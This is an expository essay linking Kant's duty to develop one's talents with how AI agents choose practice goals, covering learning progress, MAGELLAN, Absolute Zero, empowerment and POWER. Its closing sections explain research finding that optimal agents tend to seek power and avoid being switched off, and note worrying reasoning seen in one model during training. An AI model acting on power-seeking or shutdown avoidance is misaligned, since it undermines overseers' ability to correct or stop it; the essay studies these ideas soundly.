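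Baumann concludes that the normative basis of the duty is still a "construction site" for anyone who wants to defend it today. He also points to a passage in the earlier *Critique of Practical Reason* where Kant rejects perfection, understood as fitness for all kinds of ends, as a foundation for morality, because such fitness is good only in relation to ends that someone already has. The *Doctrine of Virtue* avoids contradicting this only if fitness gets its authority from humanity. The third argument is therefore stronger than the first, but it depends on the general argument that reason prescribes ends. Someone who doubts that people must make humanity an end has no reason to accept what follows about talents.

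### Whether a person can release herself

If Marta lends a friend fifty euros, she can cancel the debt. So if she owes it to herself to develop her mind, it seems she could release herself whenever her lessons became dull, and a requirement she can cancel at will is hardly a duty.

Kant's *Doctrine of the elements of ethics*, the main part of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, begins with a closely related puzzle. To have a duty is to be bound, and in a duty to oneself the "I" that binds is also the "I" that is bound. Kant says that this is a contradiction if "I" has the same sense both times, so a solution needs two senses. Cureton and Hill explain in *Kant on Virtue and the Virtues* that Kant uses two notions of the will. Legislative reason (*Wille*) imposes the moral law on a person even when she disobeys it, while the power of choice (*Willkür*) is her capacity to choose whether to do what reason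 prescribes.

This distinction gives a good answer to the objection. Letting herself off would be Marta's choice, and the law binds her choices. A member of parliament who helped write the speed limit can't suspend it while driving. She could later vote to repeal it, but Marta's reason couldn't repeal a law for her alone if that law holds for every rational will. The answer depends on Kant's claim that there is such a law, which he never managed to prove.

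Johnson's answer relies instead on the form of the duty. According to Baiasu, he begins with the duty to help others. No particular person in need has a right to any particular act of help, so none of them can cancel the duty. If Marta offers to carry a stranger's suitcase and he refuses, she still has to help somebody at some point. In the same way, Marta has no claim on herself to attend class this Tuesday, and she may skip it. But she owes it to herself to develop some ability, at some time and to some extent. She could waive that only by giving up her own development as a goal altogether, which she can't do because the goal is morally required.

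Johnson can assume that the goal is required without arguing in a circle. The objection was that even a sound argument for the duty would be useless, because anyone could waive the duty. To answer it, he only has to show that, if the duty exists, a person cannot waive it, and he does.

He adds that having a duty may take less competence than waiving one. An eight-year-old can owe her brother an apology long before she is competent to waive her rights. So a person might have obligations to herself that she can't yet waive. This helps with children and perhaps with people who have addictions, but not with Marta, who is forty and fully competent.

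### What there is to improve

Kant distinguishes two senses of "perfection", the completeness of a thing and the fit between its properties and an end. The duty concerns the second, and only so far as a person can bring it about by her own efforts. For example, it can cover training her ear, but not being born with perfect pitch.

For Kant, natural perfection covers powers of mind, soul and body. Powers of mind (other translators write "spirit") are those a person can exercise by reason alone, and they produce mathematics, logic and the metaphysics of ethics. Powers of soul, such as memory and imagination, follow rules set by the understanding but also depend on experience, and they produce learning and good taste. Powers of the body matter because a person can't carry out any end without a body, so Kant makes regular, deliberate exercise part of the duty. He ranks the understanding highest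 among a person's natural powers because she also needs it to grasp her duties. Marta relies mainly on memory for her Portuguese, but she also needs the understanding to follow the grammar.

A person has this duty only towards her own perfection. Kant says it would be contradictory to make another person's perfection one's end, because that perfection consists in his ability to set ends according to his own idea of duty, which nobody else can do for him. This argument is convincing about character but less so about skills. Marta's teacher can't adopt the goal of learning Portuguese for her, but he can improve her accent. Kant could count the teacher's work as contributing to Marta's happiness, which is the other obligatory end, and say that the improvement is still Marta's own doing.

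Moral perfection is the other half of the duty. Kant expresses it in two biblical commands. "Be ye holy" requires a person to do her duty because it is her duty, without needing any other incentive. "Be ye perfect" requires her to fulfil all her duties. Cureton and Hill describe the virtue Kant has in mind as strength of will, a firm readiness to do what is right despite temptation. Someone with a basically good will can lack this strength. She may have a general policy of putting duty before self-interest and still act on a worse maxim on a particular occasion.

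Nobody can be sure how close she has come to acting from duty alone. Suppose Marta spends her evenings with a sick neighbour. She may believe that she does it from duty, but her motive could be affection or the hope of inheriting his flat. Kant thinks that people can't know their own motives well enough to be certain about even a single action, and that they often mistake timidity for virtue when only fear keeps them from crime. So the moral law can't demand a pure motive on each occasion, only the maxim of striving for one. In Kant's terms, the duty is strict in quality but wide in degree, because human nature is frail.

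The duty is therefore to make progress, not to reach perfection. Baumann connects this with the principle that people can only have duties they are able to fulfil. He also doubts that perfection, in the sense of the greatest possible goodness, is a coherent goal for human beings. Just as there is no greatest number, there may be no best possible musician or helper of the poor. This doubt is more of a problem for Kant's use of the word "perfection" than for the duty itself. Marta can tell that her Portuguese is better than it was in March without knowing what perfect Portuguese would be.

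### How much room the duty leaves

In Kant's view, ethical laws require people to have certain maxims, not to perform particular actions. A legal duty requires a specific action, such as Marta paying her 900 euros in rent by the first of the month. The duty of natural perfection requires her to make her own development an end, but nobody can work out from this whether she should study on Thursday. Kant calls this freedom latitude, and it covers both how she pursues the end and how much she does. He says that no principle of reason determines how far a person must go in cultivating her abilities, and that differences in circumstances leave the choice of occupation largely up to her.

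But he also warns against treating latitude as permission to make exceptions to the maxim. It only allows us to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love for one's parents limits what one does for one's neighbours. Taken at face value, this is very demanding. Marta could miss her class to look after her mother, since that is another duty, but she couldn't miss it to watch football.

Commentators disagree about how to combine these remarks. The debate, which Vogt describes in *Duties to Others*, has mostly concerned the duty to help people. Thomas Hill, whose 1971 article shaped the debate, holds that everyone accepts at least a minimal principle of the form "Sometimes, to some extent, one ought…". He takes the dispute to be about how much more such duties imply. A lenient reader adds little to this minimum. Marcia Baron is stricter, because she thinks the duty of moral perfection shapes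 and "stiffens" the duty to help others. Someone working on her character will become more sensitive to people's needs and will see occasions for helping that she used to overlook.

Vogt agrees that moral perfection affects the spirit in which a person does her duties, but not that it changes what those duties are. A person with mixed motives might help others consistently, and someone who has made little moral progress isn't excused from helping. Vogt is right that a person's state of character can't lower the requirement, but this doesn't fully answer Baron, who can be read as saying that improving one's character reveals more of what the duty required all along.

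For natural perfection, the lenient reading fits the text better. Kant lets individuals choose which abilities to develop and how much effort to make, and his warning about exceptions applies to the maxim, not to each occasion for acting on it. Someone with a policy of keeping fit doesn't make an exception to it by skipping exercise one evening. Kant also criticises the person who treats every choice as morally significant, even the choice between fish and meat. On Vogt's interpretation, such a person has misunderstood virtue and is no more virtuous than others. This criticism would make little sense if Kant thought that only another duty could excuse an idle hour.

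This leniency has a limit. Johnson understands maxims as plans that actually guide what people do. If Marta says for twenty years that she values her own development but never opens a book, takes a lesson or learns to fix anything, she doesn't have the maxim, even though she didn't fail on any particular evening. Kant gives fulfilling a wide duty a positive moral worth, which he writes as $+a$. Falling short has a worth of $0$, a mere lack of virtue, unless the person makes it a principle not to comply, in which case it has a worth of $-a$. Bob, who drifted through his twenties, would get $0$, while the man in the *Groundwork* who questions his maxim of neglect would get $-a$ if he then kept it.

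The latitude is much narrower for moral perfection. Marta can decide that her Portuguese is good enough and take up chess, but she can't decide that she is honest enough and turn to something else. Kant says that being too virtuous would be like making a circle too round. The only latitude comes from human weakness, which affects how far people get, not what they should aim at.

Vogt also uses the duty of natural perfection to answer how much a person has to give up for others, a question Kant scholars usually ask about charity. For Kant, Vogt argues, a person's education has moral standing of its own, so a life of helping that leaves no room to learn anything neglects a duty. A life spent entirely on research also neglects a duty, the one to help others. Modern moral philosophers tend instead to think that morality concerns other people and that one's own projects lie outside it, which implies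 that someone who sacrifices her education to help strangers gives up something morally neutral for something good. Kant's two duties limit each other, and a virtuous person has to live in a way that fulfils both. They also support each other, since people who have learned something are usually more use to others.

Vogt compares this with two other possible limits on what people owe to others. The duty to respect people makes helping them harder, because the helper must also take care not to humiliate them. Kant's remarks about a person's own "true needs" might set a limit, but he never explains them. That leaves the duty of self-development as the clearest limit in his system. The result is a little strange. Marta may keep her Tuesday class while others are in need because the class falls under a duty, whereas many people would say that her love of it is reason enough. Vogt also acknowledges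 that hardly anyone today accepts Kant's arguments for duties to oneself. A modern Kantian who drops these duties loses this limit and needs to find another.

### Medicine, music or neither

Ines is twenty. She has a place at medical school and an offer to study the cello at a conservatory. Her grandmother has left her enough money to live on for the rest of her life, so she could also turn both down and do nothing in particular.

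The duty rules out the third option if Ines means it as a plan for life, even if she can afford it and would enjoy it. Nor does it matter that she has no need to earn a living, since Kant thinks that need could never create an obligation. But she may take a year off, or even spend her life without a profession, provided that she does something with her abilities, such as learning to restore old furniture or reading her way through the history of Portugal. The duty excludes only a settled policy of leaving her abilities unused, or drifting into a life where they go unused.

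The duty of self-perfection does not determine whether Ines should pursue medicine or music. Kant says that people should choose among trades, business and the learned professions according to the life they would like and their own estimate of their abilities. Ines would therefore have a reason to reconsider surgery if her hands shook, or the cello if she couldn't hear when she was out of tune. She has no duty to choose the career in which she would achieve the most, or to develop both talents equally. If she practises the cello six hours a day, she can let her chemistry lapse.

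Kant says that people owe it to themselves to be useful to the world, because this belongs to the worth of the humanity they represent. This doesn't require Ines to choose medicine. Baumann finds the remark surprisingly utilitarian, though he doesn't think it is Kant's main point. Vogt observes that it doesn't lead Kant to moralise about careers, since he leaves the choice to the individual in the same passage. A cellist can be useful, and can help people in other ways too. If Ines chooses music, she still has the duty to promote other people's happiness, but she doesn't have to fulfil it through her job.

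Other duties can rule out options that this one permits. Suppose there is no legacy and Ines has a younger brother who depends on her. If music wouldn't pay enough to support them both, she may have to choose medicine because of what she owes her brother. Either choice would have satisfied her duty to develop herself. If she were so poor that she had to start work at sixteen, she might have neither option. According to Baiasu, Johnson denies that failures of self-improvement caused by poverty are moral failings, but he doesn't think that having less releases anyone from the duty to make what she can of herself.

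Moral perfection matters whichever career Ines picks, because it concerns her reasons for doing her duty. As a doctor, she might treat a difficult man patiently because she owes it to him or because her supervisor is watching. She should aim to act for the first reason, though she may never know whether she has. As a cellist, she would face the same question when deciding whether to keep a promise to play a badly paid charity concert.

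Suppose she chooses the cello, practises hard for ten years and never gets into an orchestra. Cureton and Hill point out that virtue, for Kant, doesn't depend on success. She has done what the duty required, perhaps more fully than a gifted classmate who never had to try. At thirty-five she is free to give up music and apply to medical school, because the cello was a discretionary end. She had a duty to be ready for new ends because she couldn't know at twenty which ones she would adopt.

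## How learning progress chooses what an agent practises

Kant lets Ines decide how to divide her hours between the cello and everything else. An engineer who builds an autotelic agent has to be more specific, because a program needs a definite rule for picking its next goal. A robot arm with a few blocks in front of it has far more possible goals than it has time to attempt. If it picked at random, it would waste much of its practice on goals it had already mastered or could never reach.

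Under a common rule, an agent practises whatever it is currently getting better at. The measure of this is learning progress, the rate at which the agent's competence at a goal is changing. People seem to follow a similar rule when they are free to choose what to learn.

### One training cycle

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that controls a simulated robot arm facing two cubes on a table. Its engineers gave it four types of goal: moving the gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, picking up a cube and placing it somewhere, and stacking one cube on the other. Each type covers many specific targets.

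1. The agent samples a goal. It draws a type according to its current odds, then draws a target of that type at random.
2. It attempts the goal, using its current policy to move the gripper, and stores what happened.
3. It scores the attempt. The achievement function returns 0 if the result is close enough to the target and −1 if it isn't. The agent also scores stored attempts against other goals that they happened to achieve.
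4. It updates the policy, using a batch of these scored attempts.
5. It updates its estimate of its own competence. In about one attempt in ten, the agent tests itself on a random goal, leaving out the random variation that it normally adds to its movements in order to explore. Its competence at a type of goal is its success rate over the most recent tests of that type.
6. It changes the odds for the next draw, giving more weight to types on which its competence has been changing.

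The odds determine both which goals the agent attempts and which goals it learns about from its stored attempts. If the odds for three types of goal are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the agent uses 60% of each training batch to learn about the first type, including attempts it originally made for another purpose.

To define learning progress exactly, let $C_i^{\text{recent}}$ be the agent's success rate in its latest tests on goal $i$, and $C_i^{\text{old}}$ its success rate in an equal number of tests just before those. Then

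$$LP_i = \left| C_i^{\text{recent}} - C_i^{\text{old}} \right|.$$

If there are $N$ goals, or $N$ types of goal, the probability of choosing goal $i$ is

$$p_i = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{LP_i}{\sum_j LP_j}.$$

The agent chooses a constant share $\varepsilon$ of its goals uniformly at random and the rest with probability proportional to learning progress. Without the random choices, it would never return to a goal once its competence at that goal had stopped changing, so it would never find out if the goal had become learnable.

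### A worked example

Suppose the arm has three goals. Goal A is to touch a point with the gripper, B is to push the red block into the far left corner, and C is to stack one block on another. Between the older tests and the recent ones, competence rises from 0.95 to 0.96 on A and from 0.30 to 0.50 on B, and stays at 0.02 on C. Learning progress is therefore 0.01, 0.20 and 0, which adds up to 0.21. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, each goal gets a third of that, about 0.067, from the uniform share. The other 0.8 depends on progress:

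$$p_A = 0.067 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.01}{0.21} \approx 0.10$$

$$p_B = 0.067 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.20}{0.21} \approx 0.83$$

$$p_C = 0.067 + 0.8 \times \frac{0}{0.21} \approx 0.07$$

The agent spends about 83 out of a hundred attempts pushing the block. Ines would follow the same rule if she spent most of the evening on the piece that was improving fastest, ran briefly through her scales, and tried a few bars of a concerto still far too hard for her.

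The table follows the same agent through three more periods. Each cell gives the change in competence and then the resulting odds.

| Period | Goal A (touch) | Goal B (push) | Goal C (stack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B improves quickly | 0.95 → 0.96, odds 0.10 | 0.30 → 0.50, odds 0.83 | 0.02 → 0.02, odds 0.07 |
| B improves more slowly | 0.96 → 0.96, odds 0.07 | 0.50 → 0.60, odds 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.02, odds 0.07 |
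| B levels off | 0.96 → 0.97, odds 0.87 | 0.60 → 0.60, odds 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.02, odds 0.07 |
| A slips while C improves | 0.97 → 0.71, odds 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.60, odds 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.22, odds 0.41 |

When B's progress halves, its chance of being chosen rises slightly, because B is now the only goal on which the arm's performance is changing. Once B levels off at 0.60, that chance falls to 0.07, although the arm still fails four times in ten. Whether the arm should give up on B depends on why it has stopped improving. If the table is so slippery that the block slides off course 40% of the time whatever the arm does, more practice is useless. If the arm would do better with a grip it hasn't learned yet, the 7% of attempts that still go to B could reveal new progress later.

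The third period also shows a weakness in the formula. A change of one percentage point gives goal A 87% of the practice, because dividing by total progress inflates small changes when nothing else is changing. If no competence changed, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the program would need a fallback such as choosing uniformly. In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues mention a variant that multiplies progress by the failure rate, so that the agent favours goals it is still bad at. That would reduce A's share whenever another goal was improving, but not when A was the only goal changing.

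In the last period, the agent has begun to forget how to touch a point. This can happen because a single neural network handles all the goals, so training on one can damage performance on another. If learning progress kept its sign, A would score −0.26, and a rule that favoured improvement would steer the agent away from the skill it was losing. With the absolute value, a loss of 0.26 counts as much towards practising a goal as a gain of 0.26. In one run of CURIOUS, competence at picking up and placing a cube dropped after about 80,000 attempts, and the agent then became more likely to practise it without any intervention.

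But the absolute value measures changes in competence, not its level. If A fell to 0.71 and stayed there, its progress would soon be zero, just as if the agent had mastered it. The rule works only if the extra practice after the fall starts to improve the skill, since that improvement keeps the odds of practising A high while the skill recovers.

### Why progress is preferred to novelty or difficulty

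An agent rewarded for novelty could get stuck on anything random. If a television beside a robot showed static, every frame would be different, so the robot could watch it forever without learning anything. An agent that always chose the hardest goals would get stuck on impossible ones. A robot arm, for example, would spend its time trying to push a block that was bolted to the table.

A more sensible rule is to favour goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent achieves sometimes but not always. The agent then ignores goals it has already mastered and goals it cannot achieve. But as Colas and colleagues explain, a success rate can be middling either because the agent has not mastered the goal yet or because chance decides the outcome. Suppose one goal is to make a tossed coin land heads. The success rate will stay near 0.5 however long the agent practises, so a rule based on difficulty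 would treat the coin as nearly ideal training material, even though the true learning progress is zero.

The CURIOUS experiments tested this advantage by adding up to seven distracting types of goal to the four learnable ones. The distractors involved pushing cubes that were out of the arm's reach and moved randomly. The researchers compared CURIOUS with an otherwise identical agent that chose types at random. With seven distractors, the random agent would spend on average only four in eleven attempts on something it could learn. CURIOUS learned faster, and its lead grew with the number of distractors.

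In another test, the researchers trained the agents for almost 240,000 attempts and then shifted where they perceived one cube to be, which ruined their ability to push it. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 attempts, while the random agent needed 78,000. This test is better evidence for the value of the absolute difference than the single run in which forgetting happened by itself, because it compares ten trials of each agent after the same setback.

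The use of learning progress as a reward long predates CURIOUS. In the 1990s, researchers rewarded programs for improving their predictions, and in 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested rewarding improvements in competence instead. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) describes a method with two levels. The higher level generates and selects goals using measures such as progress in competence. The lower level explores, on a shorter time scale, which movements will achieve the chosen goal.

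*Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (2011) describes the same architecture as a kind of babbling with goals. The architecture scores an attempt by how similar the final state is to the goal, so the best possible score is zero and a worse miss gets a lower score. A robot that misses a target by ten centimetres and later by five has improved, but its success rate is zero both times. Graded scores can reveal such progress before the agent has ever achieved the goal, at least when there is a sensible way to measure how close it came.

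### Noisy estimates

The worked example treats competence as something the agent can simply look up. In fact the agent has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts, and this brings back some of the trouble with randomness. Suppose the agent compares its latest 50 coin tosses with the 50 before them. The true success rate is 0.5 throughout, but two samples of 50 will rarely match exactly. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

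$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.1,$$

and its absolute value averages about 0.08. So the coin will typically appear to show eight times as much progress as goal A did. The absolute value makes this worse, because a lucky run and an unlucky run both count as progress and never cancel out.

With longer samples of 5,000 tosses each, the coin's apparent progress would average only 0.008, but the estimate would respond far more slowly to real changes. Colas and colleagues acknowledge such a delay in CURIOUS, which can keep practising types of goal it has already mastered and be slow to start on types that have just become learnable. Learning progress is a more reliable guide than difficulty when outcomes are random, but only to the extent that the agent can run enough tests.

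Ideally, an agent should choose goals by how much it would improve if it practised them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) point out in *MAGELLAN* that nobody can measure this in advance, so most methods use past progress as a substitute. Past progress is least reliable as a guide when improvement is about to start or has just stopped. An agent that relies on it keeps choosing a goal for a while after it has stopped improving, and can't distinguish an impossible goal from a hard one it hasn't yet managed even once, because it has made no progress on either.

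### Thousands of goals

These difficulties grow with the number of goals. Gaven and colleagues trained an agent on 25,000 goals for 500,000 attempts. Spread evenly, that is 20 attempts per goal, too few to fill one sample of 50. The agent could regularly test itself on every goal, but testing each goal once after every 1,000 attempts would mean 25 tests for each attempt at learning.

Experts can sort goals into groups so that the agent needs only one estimate of learning progress per group, as CURIOUS did with its four types of goal. But one average can hide large differences within a group, and separate estimates for each group don't capture how practice in one group helps with another. The experts also have to know enough about the goals to sort them properly.

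MAGELLAN replaces the groups with a learned prediction. The agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, plays a text-based game called Little-Zoo. In each round it reads an instruction and a list of the objects in front of it. Picking up an object takes only two actions, but growing a lion takes at least ten, because the agent has to water a seed, give the grown plant to a baby herbivore such as a cow, and then give the grown herbivore to a baby lion. In the experiments, 80% of the goals are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water. Only about one goal in a thousand involves growing a carnivore and is achievable.

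A second version of the same language model takes the same text as the agent and outputs the probability that the agent will succeed. The system trains this predictor on the goals and outcomes of the latest 5,000 attempts, and also keeps older versions of it. Learning progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the current prediction and an older one. The share of goals the agent chooses at random falls from 100% to 20% as training goes on.

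The benefit comes from how the model represents similarities between goals. When the agent learns to grow a wolf, the predictor can also raise its estimate for growing a coyote, which the agent may never have tried. This depends on training the predictor's representation of the goals. When the researchers froze the language model's representation and trained only a small network on top, the agent did not progress beyond growing plants.

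Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four conventional methods of estimating progress. Two pause training to run separate tests, and two use the results of ordinary practice. In each pair, one method tracks every goal individually and the other tracks groups of goals defined by experts. Separate testing was too resource-intensive to use throughout training, so the full comparison included only the two practice-based methods and an agent that chose goals uniformly at random.

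Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups that reached a success rate of 90% in all four categories of achievable goal. Agents that tracked each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores. The method with expert-defined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the researchers had helped it greatly by putting all the impossible goals into a separate group. Once the agent found no progress in that group, it could neglect 20,000 goals at once.

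The researchers also checked how well each method predicted success on goals the agent had never practised. The average error was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 for expert groups and 0.53 for tracking goals separately. For carnivores alone, the error was 0.30 for MAGELLAN and zero for tracking goals separately. The zero error is little evidence that the method predicts well, because it assumes a success rate of zero on every unfamiliar goal and its agents never learned to grow carnivores.

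When the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training, the outcome depended on what the agent was learning at the time. If the agent was making progress on carnivore goals, MAGELLAN carried that progress over to the new ones and kept up with the expert groups. If it was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to carry over, and the expert groups led the agent to new learnable goals sooner.

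MAGELLAN can use a success on one goal to predict progress on similar goals, but the first success still depends on random exploration. Of the almost 20 million goals in Little-Zoo, 92% are impossible. Gaven and colleagues found that random choices would uncover learnable goals too slowly for their computing budget, so they used a selection in which 80% were impossible. They also warn against extending their results from a small model in a controlled game to learning in the real world.

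### Choosing goals by difficulty after practice

Other recent systems still use difficulty to choose what an agent practises, but try to measure it better. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) presents ULEE, a method that trains an agent on goals it sets itself before it faces any outside task. The agent moves through small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where it can handle objects that interact according to hidden rules.

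In each world, a separate search policy explores first. It earns more reward for reaching states that would be difficult for the main agent to reach, and those states become candidate goals. The system then chooses at random among candidates with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. The main agent gets several episodes to work on the chosen goal, which it has to infer from the rewards.

ULEE's measure of difficulty ignores the early episodes:

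$$d = 1 - (\text{success rate over the last } K \text{ episodes}).$$

If an agent fails all its first attempts at a goal but succeeds in 70% of its later ones, the goal has a difficulty of 0.3. A measure based on first attempts would rate the same goal as impossible. ULEE uses a network to predict these difficulties, because running the agent for many episodes on every candidate goal would take too long.

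This brings difficulty closer to learning progress because it accounts for what practice can achieve, but it still doesn't compare the agent's performance before and after practice. If the agent had a success rate of 0.5 by chance alone, the goal would fall well within ULEE's limits even though there was nothing to learn. Impossible goals should be less of a problem than in Little-Zoo, because the search policy has to reach a state before it can become a candidate.

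On unfamiliar tasks, an agent trained with ULEE reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as one acting at random. It beat DIAYN, an earlier method that learns a set of distinguishable skills without outside rewards, by a similar margin. Measuring difficulty after adaptation worked better than measuring it on first attempts, especially in the harder worlds. In two of the three task sets, however, the agent still earned no reward on 60% of the tasks after adapting. Pappalardo didn't test ULEE against an agent that selected goals by learning progress, so the experiments don't show which rule is better.

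### Language models that write their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses difficulty to guide a language model that sets its own training problems. The model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short computer program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it predicts the output, finds an input that produces a given output, or reconstructs a program from example inputs and outputs. The computer checks the answers. The researchers supplied only one problem, a trivial program that returns its input.

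The solver attempts each new problem several times. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.125 when seven succeed, 0.5 when four succeed and 0.875 when only one does, but nothing when all or none succeed. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver still gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say it rewards moderately difficult problems most.

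They also describe the proposer as maximising the model's learning progress, but the reward depends only on the solver's current success rate and doesn't compare it with an earlier one. This is probably because a newly written problem has no earlier success rate. A predictor like MAGELLAN's might be able to estimate how an earlier version of the solver would have done, and Gaven and colleagues suggest code as a promising area for their method.

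Absolute Zero partly guards against the coin-toss problem by running each proposed program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ, which removes most programs that depend on chance. However, a problem can be unlearnable without being random. For example, a program could scramble a long number in a complicated way and return the last digit of the result. The same input would always give the same answer, but a solver that could only guess would be right about one time in ten. If exactly one of eight guesses was correct, the proposer would receive a reward of 0.875 for a problem from which the solver learned nothing. The system would have to rely on such problems being rare.

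The formula also treats forgetting differently from the way learning progress does. If the solver starts to fail at a kind of problem it had mastered, the success rate drops below 1 and the proposer can earn a reward for such problems again, without the formula needing an absolute value. But the reward for slight forgetting is small (0.125 for a fall from eight successes to seven), so the proposer has much more to gain from problems at the edge of the solver's ability.

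Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a coding model with 7 billion parameters, and the model's average score on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. The method also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

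The advantage over human-selected problems didn't hold for every model. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points, while a rival method that used selected problems added 4.5. These comparisons also test the whole system at once, so some of the gain may come from solving many problems with answers that a computer can check, regardless of how the problems were chosen.

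Zhao and colleagues noticed that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning during training, which they call an "uh-oh moment", and they recommend further work on safety. The proposer's reward could not have discouraged such reasoning, because once a problem passes the checks on its format and code, the reward depends on how often the solver gets it right, not on what the problem is about.

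## Objectives that reward being ready for any goal

An agent that follows learning progress gets better at goals it can already represent and attempt. Kant's maxim also requires people to become fit for ends they haven't adopted and may never adopt. Two mathematical measures come closer to this idea. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, and POWER averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals.

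### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose between

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce what they call preparedness. People seem to value having the option. They don't imagine every evening when they might need a corkscrew and add up the benefits.

Empowerment is an attempt to measure such options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it in 2005 and summed it up as the advice to "keep your options open", everything else being equal. They treat an agent's actions as a message that the agent sends, through the world, to its own sensors. If an observer could work out from the later sensor reading $s'$ which action $a$ the agent had taken, the agent has a lot of influence over what it senses. Empowerment is the capacity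 of this channel, the largest amount of information it can carry:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'|a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s'|a)}{p(s')}.$$

Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Because the formula takes the maximum over all ways $p(a)$ of choosing actions, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading has an empowerment of zero.

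If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a square grid can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring cells, and stays where it is if it drives into a wall. In an open area it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of its moves fail, so it can reach only three cells.

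| Position | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Open area | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore leave the corner, although nobody had told it that corners were bad. It would also stay away from a corner that contained something its owner wanted. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state that offers few options.

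Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. Empowerment falls near a box the robot can't move, because the box gets in its way. If the robot can push the box, empowerment rises near it, because the robot can control the box's position as well as its own. Measured over five steps, empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 bits. The gain disappears if the robot's sensors don't register the box.

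When results are uncertain, empowerment counts only reliable influence. Suppose a robot can go left or right, but one time in ten it slides the opposite way. Its empowerment is then 0.53 bits instead of 1. If it slid the wrong way half the time, its empowerment would be zero, even though it could still end up in either place. The tossed coin that can mislead an estimate of learning progress adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent can't influence how it lands.

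An agent can increase its empowerment by moving somewhere with more options or by changing its own body. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, concentrates on the second method and uses empowerment to guide the simulated evolution of sensors and actuators. Only the second method resembles Kant's duty. If Marta moved from a village to Lisbon, she would immediately have more options, but she wouldn't have developed any of her abilities.

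### Averaging over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function $R$, which gives each state a reward. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could earn under $R$ after starting in state $s$. Averaging this over many reward functions gives the average optimal value of the state. POWER is an adjusted version:

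$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent had no control over where it started. The fraction in front turns the total reward into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot switched off for good stays in one state forever, so its expected reward is 1/2 per step. A robot that can park permanently in either of two bays will choose the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With three bays the average is 3/4, and with $n$ bays it is $n/(n+1)$. Each extra bay adds less than the one before, because the robot can use only one and probably has a fairly good one already.

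Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose a robot must choose between a left-hand corridor with one bay and a right-hand corridor with two. If an assignment of rewards makes the left corridor better, swapping the left bay's reward with that of a right-hand bay makes the right corridor better. The reverse doesn't always hold, because the best reward may be in the right-hand bay that isn't swapped. So the right corridor is optimal for at least as many assignments as the left. Similar reasoning explains why, when an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off.

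The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, but real agents are rarely optimal. The word "most" also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling rewards among states. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so nobody should treat an actual reward function as a random draw.

Not every goal favours the state with the most power. Suppose a junction has roads to three villages, and a shortcut bypasses it to reach two of them. The junction offers more options, but only people going to the third village need to go through it. Turner and colleagues construct a similar case in which moving towards greater power is optimal with probability only 1/3.

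### Why self-improvement helps with almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims would increase an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Money, for example, helps both people who want to sail round the world and people who want to feed stray cats. Self-improvement looks like an even clearer case, because having a good memory and making fewer mistakes help with almost any plan.

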